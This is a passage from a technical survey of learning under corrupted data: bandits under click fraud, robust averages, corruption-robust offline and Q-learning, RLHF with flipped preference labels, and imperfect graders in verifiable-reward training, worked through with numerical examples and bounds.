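Suppose COBE faces bots instead in the run on the two ads, and the competitor erases a click only when the platform has shown the better ad. Each base learner drops that ad after showing it 2,840 times, unless the million rounds end first. Together, the learners show it about 23,500 times, so the competitor erases about 14,000 clicks and the platform loses nearly 98,000. The test never fails, because dropping the better ad increases a learner's reported reward. On longer runs, the number of erased clicks would grow roughly like √T and the loss like T.

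### Unknown budgets in ordinary bandits

Wang and colleagues show that in ordinary bandits, an action-aware adversary with a budget of order R can force linear regret on any algorithm whose clean regret is R. This limits the possible bounds. Suppose an algorithm had regret of order T^a + C^b, where C is the corruption budget and a is at least 1/2 and below 1. Its clean regret would be of order T^a, so a budget of that order could force linear regret. At that budget the bound is T^a + T^(ab), which allows linear regret only if b is at least 1/a.

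A learner whose regret without corruption is of order √T must have a corruption term of at least order C². If its regret without corruption is logarithmic in T, the corruption term can't be any fixed power of C. But against an adversary that can't see the learner's current action before corrupting the feedback, BARBAR achieves logarithmic regret plus a term proportional to C.

Wang and colleagues reach √(AT) + AC² with an elimination algorithm, PE-WR. Each phase is twice as long as the last and allows for half as much corruption, subject to an initial cap on this budget. Once the budget falls below C, the algorithm may drop the best action, but by then each phase pulls every remaining action at least T / (4C) times, so corruption of C can shift an action's average by at most 4C² / T. The surviving actions are therefore nearly as good, and the resulting loss over T rounds is of order C², leaving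 out factors of A.

They also run elimination learners with different budgets under two existing methods for choosing among algorithms. EXP3.P gives average regret of order AC√T, and CORRAL gives √(AC) × T^(2/3). The table compares these bounds with fixed tolerances for a million rounds, leaving out A, constants and logarithms. A dash marks a bound no better than the largest possible loss of 1 million.

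| Method | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance, B = 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | – |
| Fixed tolerance, B = 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| PE-WR | 1,100 | 11,000 | – | – |
| EXP3.P | 10,000 | 100,000 | – | – |
| CORRAL | 31,600 | 100,000 | 316,000 | – |

For each adaptive method, some fixed tolerance does at least as well at every level of corruption, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A tolerance of √T matches or beats PE-WR and EXP3.P, and a tolerance of T^(2/3) beats CORRAL. He et al. show something similar for linear contextual bandits, where CW-OFUL with B = R/d has the best possible order among algorithms with clean regret R.

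The regret a designer accepts on honest clicks determines how much click-bot fraud the platform can withstand. When clicks on the two ads are honest, raising B from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the loss of elimination with widened intervals from 3,400 to 23,600 clicks. A budget that is too low can lead to a loss of nearly 100,000 clicks, so it seems sensible to set B well above the largest attack the platform expects.

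## Learning when a fixed fraction of the data is false

If bots produce a fixed share of a platform's clicks for as long as it runs, even a well-chosen budget can't bring the average loss per round to zero. A designer can only try to keep the remaining loss small. The smallest achievable loss depends on the corrupted fraction epsilon and on whether the adversary can choose which records to falsify. Most methods for this setting start by replacing the ordinary average with one that a few false values can't move far.

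### Averages that tolerate false values

Suppose ten orders earn a shop 5, 4, 7, 3, 6, 5, 4, 6, 5 and 5 euros, an average of 5. If an adversary changes the fifth value from 6 to 1,000, the average jumps to 104.4. Two other estimates hardly move:

- The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Here it drops 3 and 1,000, and the other eight values average 5.1.
- The median of means averages small groups and takes the middle result. The five successive pairs average 4.5, 5, 502.5, 5 and 5, so the estimate is 5.

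The trimmed mean and the median of means both fail if too many values are false. Two large false values are enough to distort a trimmed mean that drops only one value from each end, and false values in three of the five pairs are enough to distort the median of means. The plain median tolerates more false values, but it estimates a different quantity. For an ad that 60% of visitors click on, the median reward is 1, while the mean is 0.6.

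Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, use a version of the trimmed mean with a proven error bound. It takes M records, of which at most a fraction epsilon are false, and works as follows:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and find the two values that cut off a share z at each end, where z = 8 × epsilon + 24 × ln(4/δ) / M.
3. In the second half, replace any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, then average.

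With 10,000 records, epsilon = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, z is about 0.094. If σ is the standard deviation of the honest values, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most of order

σ × [ √epsilon + √(ln(4/δ) / M) ].

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but no method can remove the first. Suppose product X never earns anything, while product Y earns 10 euros on 1% of orders and nothing on the rest, so Y averages 0.1 euros with a standard deviation of about 1. An adversary that can falsify 1% of X's records can make them look exactly like Y's. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.05 euros for one of the two products, however many records there are. If the falsified fraction is epsilon, the same construction gives averages that differ by about σ√epsilon.

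The median of means has an error of the same order. If each group has 1/(4 × epsilon) records, which is 25 for epsilon = 0.01, the false records can spoil at most a quarter of the groups. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity falls far from its average, implies that at most about a ninth of the groups without false records have means that are off by more than 3σ/√25 = 0.6σ. The spoiled and inaccurate groups together make up less than half of the total, so with many groups the median of their means is off by at most 0.6σ, or 6σ√epsilon in general.

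The error is smaller when honest values lie in a known, narrow range, because the learner can clip every report to that range. The false records then shift the average by at most epsilon times the width of the range. Clicks are 0 or 1, so falsifying 1% of the records changes the measured click rate by at most 0.01.

### Learning from a fixed log

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must choose a policy from a fixed log, without collecting more data. Each record lists a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Since there are no rounds to sum regret over, researchers measure the result by the best policy's value minus the learned policy's value.

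Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary read the whole log and replace up to a fraction epsilon of the records with anything it likes. They assume a linear MDP with d known features, in which the rewards are linear as well. Their algorithm is a robust form of least-squares value iteration:

1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step of an episode.
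2. Starting with the last step, take each record in that step's part and add its reward to the estimated value of its next state.
3. Predict these sums from the features with a robust regression method.
4. Subtract a penalty if the log covers some choices poorly, and clip the result to the range of possible values.
5. In every state, choose the action with the highest result. Then go back one step and repeat.

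This is the Bellman equation again, with a regression in place of exact averages. Zhang and colleagues allow any regression method with an error guarantee of a kind common in robust statistics. Splitting the log ensures that the value estimates for the next step come from different records than the current regression uses. This simplifies the proof but leaves each regression with only 1/H of the data.

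### Why the loss grows with the number of features

A log of 10,000 records with 10 states and two actions has 20 possible combinations of state and action, so at least one combination appears in at most 500 records. With epsilon = 0.01, the adversary can falsify 100 records. If all 100 are from that combination, at least 20% of its records are false.

Suppose this action's reported average is 0.7 and the other action in that state has a true average of 0.6. The first action's true average may also be 0.7, or it may be 0.5, with 100 false rewards making up the difference. The log looks the same in both cases, so whichever action the learner picks, it loses 0.1 in one of them. If it faces this choice at each of 10 steps, the loss adds up to 1 out of a possible 10.

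Zhang and colleagues prove that the unavoidable loss for a linear model with d features is, in general, of order dH × epsilon. A table of 20 unrelated entries is such a model with d = 20. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and knows only how often each combination appears, not the actual records. It also holds if the learner decides in advance how to collect the data. Once d reaches 1/epsilon, which is 100 features for 1% corruption, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result for every problem.

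The error here grows with the dimension because the learner has to estimate many separate averages from one log, and the adversary can concentrate on the average with the least data. In robust statistics, the error in estimating a single mean need not grow with the dimension. An online learner faces the same loss as the learner here if the adversary is action-aware. When C = epsilon × T, a total loss of order dC is a loss of order d × epsilon per round.

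### When the log covers everything

Let ξ be the smallest amount of evidence that the log provides in any direction of the feature space, per record. In a table of separate entries, ξ is the share of records that belong to the rarest combination, so it is at most 1/d. If ξ is above zero, robust value iteration works without a penalty. With unlimited data, the remaining loss is at most of order

(σ + H) × H² × epsilon / ξ.

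For the best possible ξ of 1/d, this is H³d × epsilon when H is large compared with the noise σ. It matches the lower bound's dependence on d and epsilon but is H² times larger. If the regression method doesn't need epsilon or ξ as an input, neither does the algorithm.

The extra factors of H matter in practice. With 20 equally common combinations, H = 10, σ = 1 and 1% corruption, the expression equals 220, although no policy can earn more than 10. Even without the omitted constants, it is below 10 only when fewer than about 1 record in 2,200 is false.

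### Pessimism when coverage is poor

Real logs rarely cover every choice. Suppose a log has 5,000 records of one offer, with an average reward of 0.5, and three records of another, each with a reward of 1. An online learner could reasonably try the second offer, because new feedback would correct a mistaken estimate. An offline learner gets no new feedback, so it should discount estimates based on little data.

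Pessimism does this by subtracting an uncertainty term from each estimate, where optimism would add one. The term is usually √(ln M / n), where n is the number of records for that offer and M is the total number of records. The first offer then scores 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46 and the second scores 1 − 1.69 = −0.69, so the learner picks the first.

When some records are false, the penalty must also cover the adversary's changes. For a combination that makes up a share v of the log, the allowance that Lykouris and colleagues make for corrupted episodes in the online setting corresponds to a penalty of H × epsilon / v. Zhang and colleagues use H × √(epsilon / v). If epsilon = 0.01 and the combination has 25% of the records, the older penalty is 0.04H and the newer one is 0.2H. If it has 0.01% of the records, the older penalty is 100H and the newer one is 10H.

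The difference matters more in linear models, where the older penalty can far exceed the harm an adversary could do. Zhang and colleagues simulated a log of a million records with three features and 1% corruption, and made the data vary less and less along one feature. The older penalty grew rapidly, while the new one and the largest possible error stayed bounded. The older penalty was tighter when coverage was good.

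The resulting guarantee compares the learner with any policy that the log covers. In a table, coverage is the largest ratio κ between how often the comparison policy uses a combination and that combination's share of the log. If a policy uses a combination 10% of the time and the log contains it 5% of the time, the ratio is 2. With unlimited data, the learned policy is worse than the comparison policy by at most of order

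[ (σ + H) × H + H²√d ] × √(dκ × epsilon).

So the learner needs data on only one good policy, not on bad ones. The tradeoff is that the loss grows with √epsilon instead of epsilon. For d = 20, H = 10, σ = 1 and κ = 2, the expression is below 10 only if fewer than about 1 record in 120,000 is false. Zhang and colleagues think a better dependence on epsilon would need a new, tighter penalty.

### Why the learner has to know epsilon

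The pessimistic algorithm needs epsilon, or a close upper limit on it, to set its penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no algorithm can do without this knowledge. Their argument uses a log of two actions. In a log of 10,000 records, let 100 be of the first action, all with a reward of 1, and let the other 9,900 be of the second action, with an average reward of 0.5. Two explanations fit:

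- The log is honest, and the first action always earns 1.
- The first action always earns 0, and an adversary changed all 100 of its rewards.

If an algorithm's loss on honest logs shrinks to zero as the log grows, it has to choose the first action. Under the second explanation, that choice loses 0.5 per decision, even though the log contains 9,900 honest records of the better action. An algorithm that allows for 1% corruption would choose the second action and avoid that loss, but it would lose 0.5 per decision if the log were honest.

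An online learner could find out by trying the first action a few thousand times. If only 1% of all records are false, the adversary could no longer falsify most of that action's rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite an online policy-gradient method that finds a policy within order √(κ × epsilon) of the best for any epsilon, without knowing its value, provided it is given an exploration policy with good coverage.

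### Weights for records in a log

Counting false records gives a tiny change the same weight as a huge one. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the total size C of the changes, measured with the Bellman operator. The adversary acts during data collection and can't rewrite the finished log. It sees the state and action, then changes the reward and the next state before the collector sees them.

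The defence gives less weight to uncertain observations, as CW-OFUL does online. An online learner can compute each weight from earlier data, but in a fixed log the uncertainty of every record depends on the weights of all the others. Ye and colleagues therefore compute the weights by repetition:

1. Give every record a weight of 1.
2. Compute each record's uncertainty u from the whole weighted log.
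3. Set each weight to min(1, α / u), where α is a small constant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weight changes by more than a factor of two.

If 100 records of a single action with its own feature share a weight w, then u is 1/√(1 + 100w). With α = 0.02, the procedure lowers the weight from 1 to 0.20, then 0.092, then 0.064, where it stops. The exact solution is 0.048. The weights can only fall from one repetition to the next, so the procedure always ends, and Ye and colleagues prove that its approximate weights limit the effect of the corruption well enough.

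The algorithm then works backwards through the steps with weighted regression and a pessimistic penalty. For M episodes, its loss is at most of order

H × √(ln N / (cM)) + C / (cM)

where N measures the size of the function class and c measures how well the log explores it. For linear MDPs, the second term becomes dC/M, which matches a known lower bound. Ye and colleagues put the corresponding term in Zhang and colleagues' result at d√(C/M). With 20 features, 100,000 episodes and C = 100, these are 0.02 and 0.63. The comparison is imperfect because the two adversaries have different powers, and the weighted method needs C as an input.

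In experiments on several kinds of corrupted data, a practical version of the algorithm improved on the previous best uncertainty-based offline method by 104%. The corruption had already harmed that earlier method, so the figure doesn't measure how much performance the new method loses compared with training on clean data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) handles corrupted preference data by reducing the problem to offline reinforcement learning.

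### More features than records

The guarantees so far are useless when the number of features d exceeds the number of episodes, which is common when a deep network supplies the features. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, though the learner doesn't know which. The adversary may change a fraction epsilon of the episodes.

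If the log covers every direction, sparse robust regression can be used directly in value iteration, and the remaining loss is of order H³s√epsilon / ξ. This approach fails, even on uncorrupted data, when the log covers only one good policy. The penalty for each state and action must then account for every possible set of relevant features, which makes it so large that the guarantee is useless.

Tran and colleagues therefore switch to an actor-critic method. The critic makes a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value, and the actor shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated value. The critic doesn't need a separate penalty for every state and action. The remaining loss is of order H³√(sκ × epsilon), where κ now compares coverage only in directions that involve at most 2s features. Under the same scaling of the features, they give Zhang and colleagues' loss as H³√(dκ ×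 epsilon). With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

The regression behind this result may have to search every possible set of relevant features, and there are more than 10^33 ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000. A second regression method runs in polynomial time, but its squared prediction error is of order √epsilon instead of epsilon. The final loss should then grow like epsilon^(1/4), which is 0.32 for 1% corruption, compared with 0.1 for √epsilon. Learning is also slow on uncorrupted data, where halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes.

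### Q-learning from a stream

Q-learning is a popular method for learning from a continuing stream of experience. Because the stream has no last step, the learner discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When the learner sees reward r and next state s′, it updates the entry to

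(1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where η is a small step size. Over time, this averages the rewards and next states that follow each action.

Q-learning averages the rewards it receives, so a few large false rewards can ruin its estimates. Maity and Mitra's 2024 paper gives an example in which one action in a state always earns 1 and the other always earns −1. If the adversary reports −299 for the first and 299 for the second in 1% of rounds, the averages become −2 and 2, and Q-learning rates the worse action higher. The adversary can make the error arbitrarily large by reporting larger numbers.

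Their robust version assumes that every iteration supplies a reward and a next state for every state and action, as a simulator could. The adversary sees everything and may falsify all the rewards in up to a fraction epsilon of the iterations so far. For each state and action, the learner does the following:

1. Add the new reward to the stored history and compute the trimmed mean of the whole history.
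2. If the result is larger in size than a threshold, cut it back to the threshold.
3. Apply the usual update, with this estimate in place of the latest reward.

The threshold is the largest possible true reward plus the trimmed mean's error bound. It rarely takes effect after the first few iterations, but it is needed because the trimmed mean has a small probability of failing. Without the threshold, a single enormous estimate would then spread through the table.

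If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and epsilon is below 1/16, then with high probability every entry of the table is within order

1 / [ (1 − γ)^2.5 × √T ] + √epsilon / (1 − γ)

of its correct value after T iterations, ignoring logarithms. The first term matches known results for honest data. The second arises because an error of √epsilon in the reward at every step adds up to √epsilon / (1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, a million iterations and 1% corruption, the terms are 0.32 and 1, while correct values can be as large as 10. The abstract describes the second term as order epsilon, but the theorem has √epsilon, which is ten times larger here.

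Maity and Mitra conjectured in 2024 that this term was unavoidable. Their 2025 paper, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, proves that for any algorithm there is a case in which the error is at least of order σ√epsilon / (1 − γ) with probability at least 1/4. For example, if a task has one state and one action, and its reward follows either Product X or Product Y, the learner can't tell which, even though the two total values differ by 0.1 / (1 − γ).

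The lower bound doesn't apply in two easier cases. If rewards have no noise, more than half the reports for each state and action are exactly right, so their median recovers the true reward. If rewards lie in a known, narrow range, clipping reduces the reward error from order √epsilon to order epsilon. So for clicks, clipping is simpler than a trimmed mean and has a better guarantee.

### One state and action at a time

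A real agent sees only one combination of state and action per step and may rarely reach some combinations. Maity and Mitra's 2025 algorithm handles this by keeping a separate reward history for each combination. It treats all rewards as 0 for an initial period, until even the rarest combination has enough data. In a problem with 20 combinations, if the rarest occurs in 1% of steps, the published formula gives an initial period of about 134,000 steps for a run of a million.

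Rewards are now corrupted at random, as in Huber's model, but a false reward can still be any number. Let v be the share of steps spent on the rarest combination. Even with unlimited data, an error of order √epsilon / (v × (1 − γ)) remains, leaving out the size of the noise. For v = 0.01, this is 100 times the lower bound. The algorithm needs v and an upper limit on epsilon as inputs. It doesn't need to know the range or variance of the rewards, because it can replace a known limit on these with a threshold that grows over time and eventually exceeds the true limit.

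Successive states in a stream also depend on each other. A visitor who is interested now will probably still be interested a moment later, so 1,000 successive records contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The 2025 analysis covers this case too. The dependence increases only the part of the error that shrinks with T, by an amount that reflects how long the state takes to become nearly independent of earlier states.

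The same result covers temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of searching for the best one. Its update moves V(s) towards r + γ × V(s′). If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, this is Q-learning with one action per state, so there is no maximum to take. False rewards bias it as they bias Q-learning, and a trimmed mean of each state's rewards gives the same protection. The lower bound also applies, since the example with X and Y has only one action. This argument covers only problems with a separate table entry for every state.

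### Why one update per epoch helps

In their 2026 paper on batching, Maity and Mitra remove the factor 1/v and also allow false next states. Their algorithm divides the stream into epochs and leaves the table unchanged during each one:

1. For every state and action, collect the reported rewards and the value that the current table gives to each reported next state.
2. At the end of the epoch, take the trimmed mean of the rewards. Clip the next-state values to the range that the table can contain, and average them.
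3. Update every entry of the table once, using these two averages.

An algorithm that updates its table at every step uses a single reported next state each time, which cannot be checked against others. If the table stays fixed for an epoch, the reported next states give comparable numbers that can be robustly averaged. These averages also vary much less than single observations, and the epochs are long enough for even the rarest combination to collect plenty of data.

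With unlimited data, the remaining error is of order

max( √epsilon_r / (1 − γ), epsilon_s / (1 − γ)² )

where epsilon_r and epsilon_s are the fractions of false rewards and false next states. A false next state can change the estimated future value by order 1/(1 − γ), and the effect again adds up over later steps, which explains the square. With 1% of each and γ = 0.9, both terms are 1. With γ = 0.99, they are 10 and 100, so false next states do more damage in tasks with a long horizon.

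When only rewards are false, the bound matches the lower bound and doesn't depend on v. This is possible because the corruption is random, so about a fraction epsilon of each combination's records are false, however rare the combination is.

The theorem requires long runs. For 20 combinations, v = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and a failure probability of 0.01, it applies only after about 64 million steps. It also assumes that each state is drawn independently, though Maity and Mitra expect known techniques to extend the theorem to a single trajectory.

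The experiments tested batched Q-learning on a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. One experiment replaced 0.1% to 1% of the rewards with −1 million and the same share of next states with random states. Even at 0.1%, the false rewards lower the average reward by about 1,000, when true averages are at most 10. Plain Q-learning failed, while the batched version settled close to the correct values. The experiments didn't include the 2025 algorithm, so they don't show how much batching adds to robust averaging.

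### Comparing the remaining errors

The table gives the order of the error that remains with unlimited data. It leaves out constants, logarithms, factors of H and the size of the noise. For the weighted log, it assumes that the total corruption C grows in proportion to the number of episodes M.

| Method | What may be false | Who picks the false records | Coverage | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
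| Robust value iteration | Whole records | Adversary | Every direction, at least ξ | epsilon / ξ |
| The same with pessimism | Whole records | Adversary | One good policy, ratio κ | d√(κ × epsilon) |
| Weighted log, linear MDP | Rewards and next states | Adversary | Good exploration of the features | dC/M |
| Sparse actor-critic | Whole episodes | Adversary | One good policy, in sparse directions | √(sκ × epsilon) |
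| Robust Q-learning, 2024 | Rewards | Adversary | Every combination in each iteration | √epsilon / (1 − γ) |
| Robust Q-learning, 2025 | Rewards | Chance | Rarest combination has share v | √epsilon / (v × (1 − γ)) |
| Batched Q-learning, 2026 | Rewards and observed next states | Chance | Rarest combination has share v > 0 | The larger of √epsilon_r / (1 − γ) and epsilon_s / (1 − γ)² |

The first four rows bound the loss of the learned policy, while the Q-learning rows bound the error in the Q-table's entries. If every entry is off by at most x, the learner may choose an action at every step whose value is 2x below that of the best action, and these losses can add up to 2x / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and x = 1, that is 20, twice the largest value any policy could have if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Epsilon must therefore be much smaller than 1% before the Q-learning bounds guarantee a good policy.

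If a sensor's errors are independent, the batched method has the strongest guarantee. If the sensor tends to fail in particular states, that guarantee no longer applies, and the designer has to allow for the larger losses of the poisoned-log case.

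## Learning from unreliable human judgements and automatic graders

A trimmed mean can discard sensor readings that are far too large, but false human judgements are harder to detect. Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Each label has only two possible values, so a false label looks exactly like an honest one.

### From comparisons to rewards

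Researchers usually assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If answers x and y have true rewards r(x) and r(y), then

P(a person picks x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x) − r(y)])).

If the two rewards are equal, people pick each answer half the time. They pick the better answer 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them. When an agent takes several steps, people compare whole trajectories, and r is the total reward along each one.

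Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers or trajectories, with a label for each pair.
2. Choose the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. If rewards are linear in known features, this is logistic regression.
3. Train the policy to earn as much of the estimated reward as possible.

Suppose 1,000 people compare answers X and Y, and 750 pick X. The estimated difference in reward is ln(750/250) = 1.10. If an adversary flips 100 of the labels that favour X, the estimate drops to ln(650/350) = 0.62. With more than 250 flips, Y appears better and the policy learns to produce Y.

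The next table shows the effect of flipping 5% of all labels, always against the better answer.

| Honest share for the better answer | Honest estimate | Estimate after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.75 |

The flips reverse the estimated order of two answers only when the answers are close in quality. But they change the estimated difference in reward most when people nearly all agree, because a small change in a probability near 1 corresponds to a large change in reward. Theorems account for this with a constant κ, the largest possible value of 1 / (P × (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. κ is about 22 if rewards never differ by more than 3, and about 22,000 if they can differ by as much as 10.

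### Trimming the least plausible labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed set of N labelled trajectory pairs. An attacker inspects the data and can alter the labels and features of up to a fraction epsilon of the pairs. The paper calls this Huber contamination, although the attacker chooses which pairs to alter. Rewards and transitions are linear in d features.

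Their reward estimate comes from trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Start with all reward weights at 0.
2. Keep the (1 − epsilon) × N comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current weights.
3. Refit the weights to those comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit hardly improves.

If the attacker can also alter features, the method first rescales them with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out outliers.

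In the example with 650 labels for X and 350 for Y, trimming 10% removes 100 of the labels for Y. The estimate becomes ln(650/250) = 0.96, much closer to the 1.10 that honest labels would give. But if all the labels were honest, trimming would still remove 100 labels for Y, and the estimate would be ln(750/150) = 1.61. Trimming doesn't identify which labels are false, so it helps most when a false label contradicts strong evidence from other comparisons. If the other comparisons imply that one answer's reward is higher by 6, a label for the other answer has a probability of only 0.25%, so the method discards it early.

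### Planning when the reward is uncertain

If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the trimmed estimate is close to the true weights. The learner can then run a corruption-robust offline method, such as Zhang and colleagues' robust value iteration, on the estimated rewards to get a policy.

With poorer coverage, very different weights may explain the labels almost equally well. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set of all weights that fit nearly as well as the estimate, and plan for the least favourable of them. Write V(π, θ) for the value of policy π under weights θ. The learner looks for the θ in the set that minimises

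[ max over π of V(π, θ) ] − V(reference policy, θ)

and then uses the best policy for that θ. The reference policy is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. Without it, subtracting a constant from every reward would make the outlook worse without changing which policy is best.

The quantity to minimise is convex in θ, so the learner can use gradient descent. If the offline method returns only a policy and its estimated value, the learner has to estimate the gradient by trying many small random changes to θ, which adds a term that grows like epsilon^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues avoid that term with a new offline method that also returns the average features its policy encounters, which give the gradient directly. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes plenty of data.

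| What the data cover | Loss compared with the best or target policy | Runs of the offline method |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction, at least ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) × epsilon^(1−o(1)) / ξ | 1 |
| The target policy, up to a ratio α | H²dκ × √(α × epsilon) + H^(5/4) × d^(3/4) × (α × epsilon)^(1/4) | H^(3/2) × d⁵ / epsilon³ |
| The target policy's average features, with ratio ν | νκH²d^(3/2) × √epsilon | 1 / (epsilon × ν) |

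The exponent 1 − o(1) means the loss is almost proportional to epsilon when epsilon is tiny, but the o(1) correction matters at practical levels. With epsilon and the failure probability both at 0.01, it multiplies the loss from reward estimation by about 18, or by about 137 once the proof's factor for trajectories with features of length 1 is included. The middle row also requires a lot of computation, on the order of 10^14 runs for H = 10, d = 20 and 1% corruption.

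The confidence set can be too large to be useful. It includes all weights whose average log-likelihood is within a margin of the estimate's, and this margin is 6 × epsilon × H√d plus a term that shrinks with more data. With H = 10, d = 20 and 1% corruption, the first term is 2.7. Setting all weights to 0 gives every label a probability of 1/2, which lowers the average log-likelihood by at most ln 2 = 0.69. So the set includes the possibility that all policies are equally good, and pessimism gives no reason to prefer any of them. With the same H and d, the margin can exclude this possibility only if corruption is below about 0.26%.

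Even the best guarantee for partial coverage requires very clean data. With the same H and d, and ν = κ = 1, the expression in the last row is below H√d, the largest possible value of a policy, only if fewer than 1 in 40,000 pairs are corrupted. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

### Several agents with different preferences

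*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which each pair of trajectories has one label for each of n agents. The method estimates each agent's rewards separately by trimmed maximum likelihood. It then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by adding up how much each agent could gain from such a change. If one of two agents could gain 0.3 and the other 0.1, the gap is 0.4.

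When the data cover every direction, the gap is of order nH × epsilon^(1−o(1)), divided by the coverage. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it, the gap grows like n√epsilon. The data must include these departures because the learner can't verify an equilibrium without knowing what an agent would gain by leaving it.

Neither algorithm is practical. The method for full coverage estimates the gap of every joint policy, and finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general even when the rewards are known. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Their algorithm for this case keeps the √epsilon rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

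### Flipped comparisons during online learning

An online learner can choose which answers to compare, so it can collect more labels where it is uncertain. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) let an adversary flip up to C labels. They apply CW-OFUL's uncertainty weighting to the maximum-likelihood fit and obtain regret of order κ × (d√T + dC), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 features, T = 1,000,000 rounds, C = 100 flips and κ = 22, the expression equals 242,000, of which 22,000 comes from the flips.

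### Automatic graders and their two error rates

When answers are easy to check, a program can replace the human. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it compares a model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model generates several answers to one question, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
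2. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

Graders can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

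Let FN be the share of correct answers that the grader rejects (false negatives) and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts (false positives). If these rates are the same for all answers, then

average reported reward = FP + J × (true reward), where J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is 0.90 for the rule-based grader and 0.50 for the language model. Subtracting the group's average removes FP, so before the division by the standard deviation, the errors on average only multiply the policy gradient by J. The update points in the right direction if J is positive, vanishes if J is 0 and points in the wrong direction if J is negative.

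Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this implies over a whole training run. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer to a given question. With a large group and small steps, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × J × p² × (1 − p)² / s(p)

where η is the learning rate and s(p) is the standard deviation of the reported rewards. For positive J, p falls to 0 however noisy the grader is. For negative J, it rises to 1.

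Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects how fast a model learns but not the final result, and that training takes roughly twice as long when J = 0.5. But their equation gives a longer delay late in training. The table lists its solutions for a grader with FP = 0.3 and FN = 0.2, with time in units of 1/η.

| Fall in the share of wrong answers | Perfect grader | Grader with J = 0.5 | Ratio |
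|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 5.3 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 10% to 1% | 14 | 78 | 5.4 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 43 | 725 | 17 |

False negatives make the delay grow. Once nearly all answers are correct, a perfect grader gives nearly all of them the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. A grader that rejects 20% of correct answers keeps the standard deviation at about 0.4, so the division magnifies differences less.

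Rad and colleagues found the predicted reversal at J = 0 when they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Gupta and Joshi quote final scores from that work of 20.8 with uncorrupted rewards and, at J = 0.3, 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives. J therefore doesn't fully determine the final score, even when errors are random. They also cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

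### Correcting the gradient

If the two error rates are known, the learner can compensate for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so.

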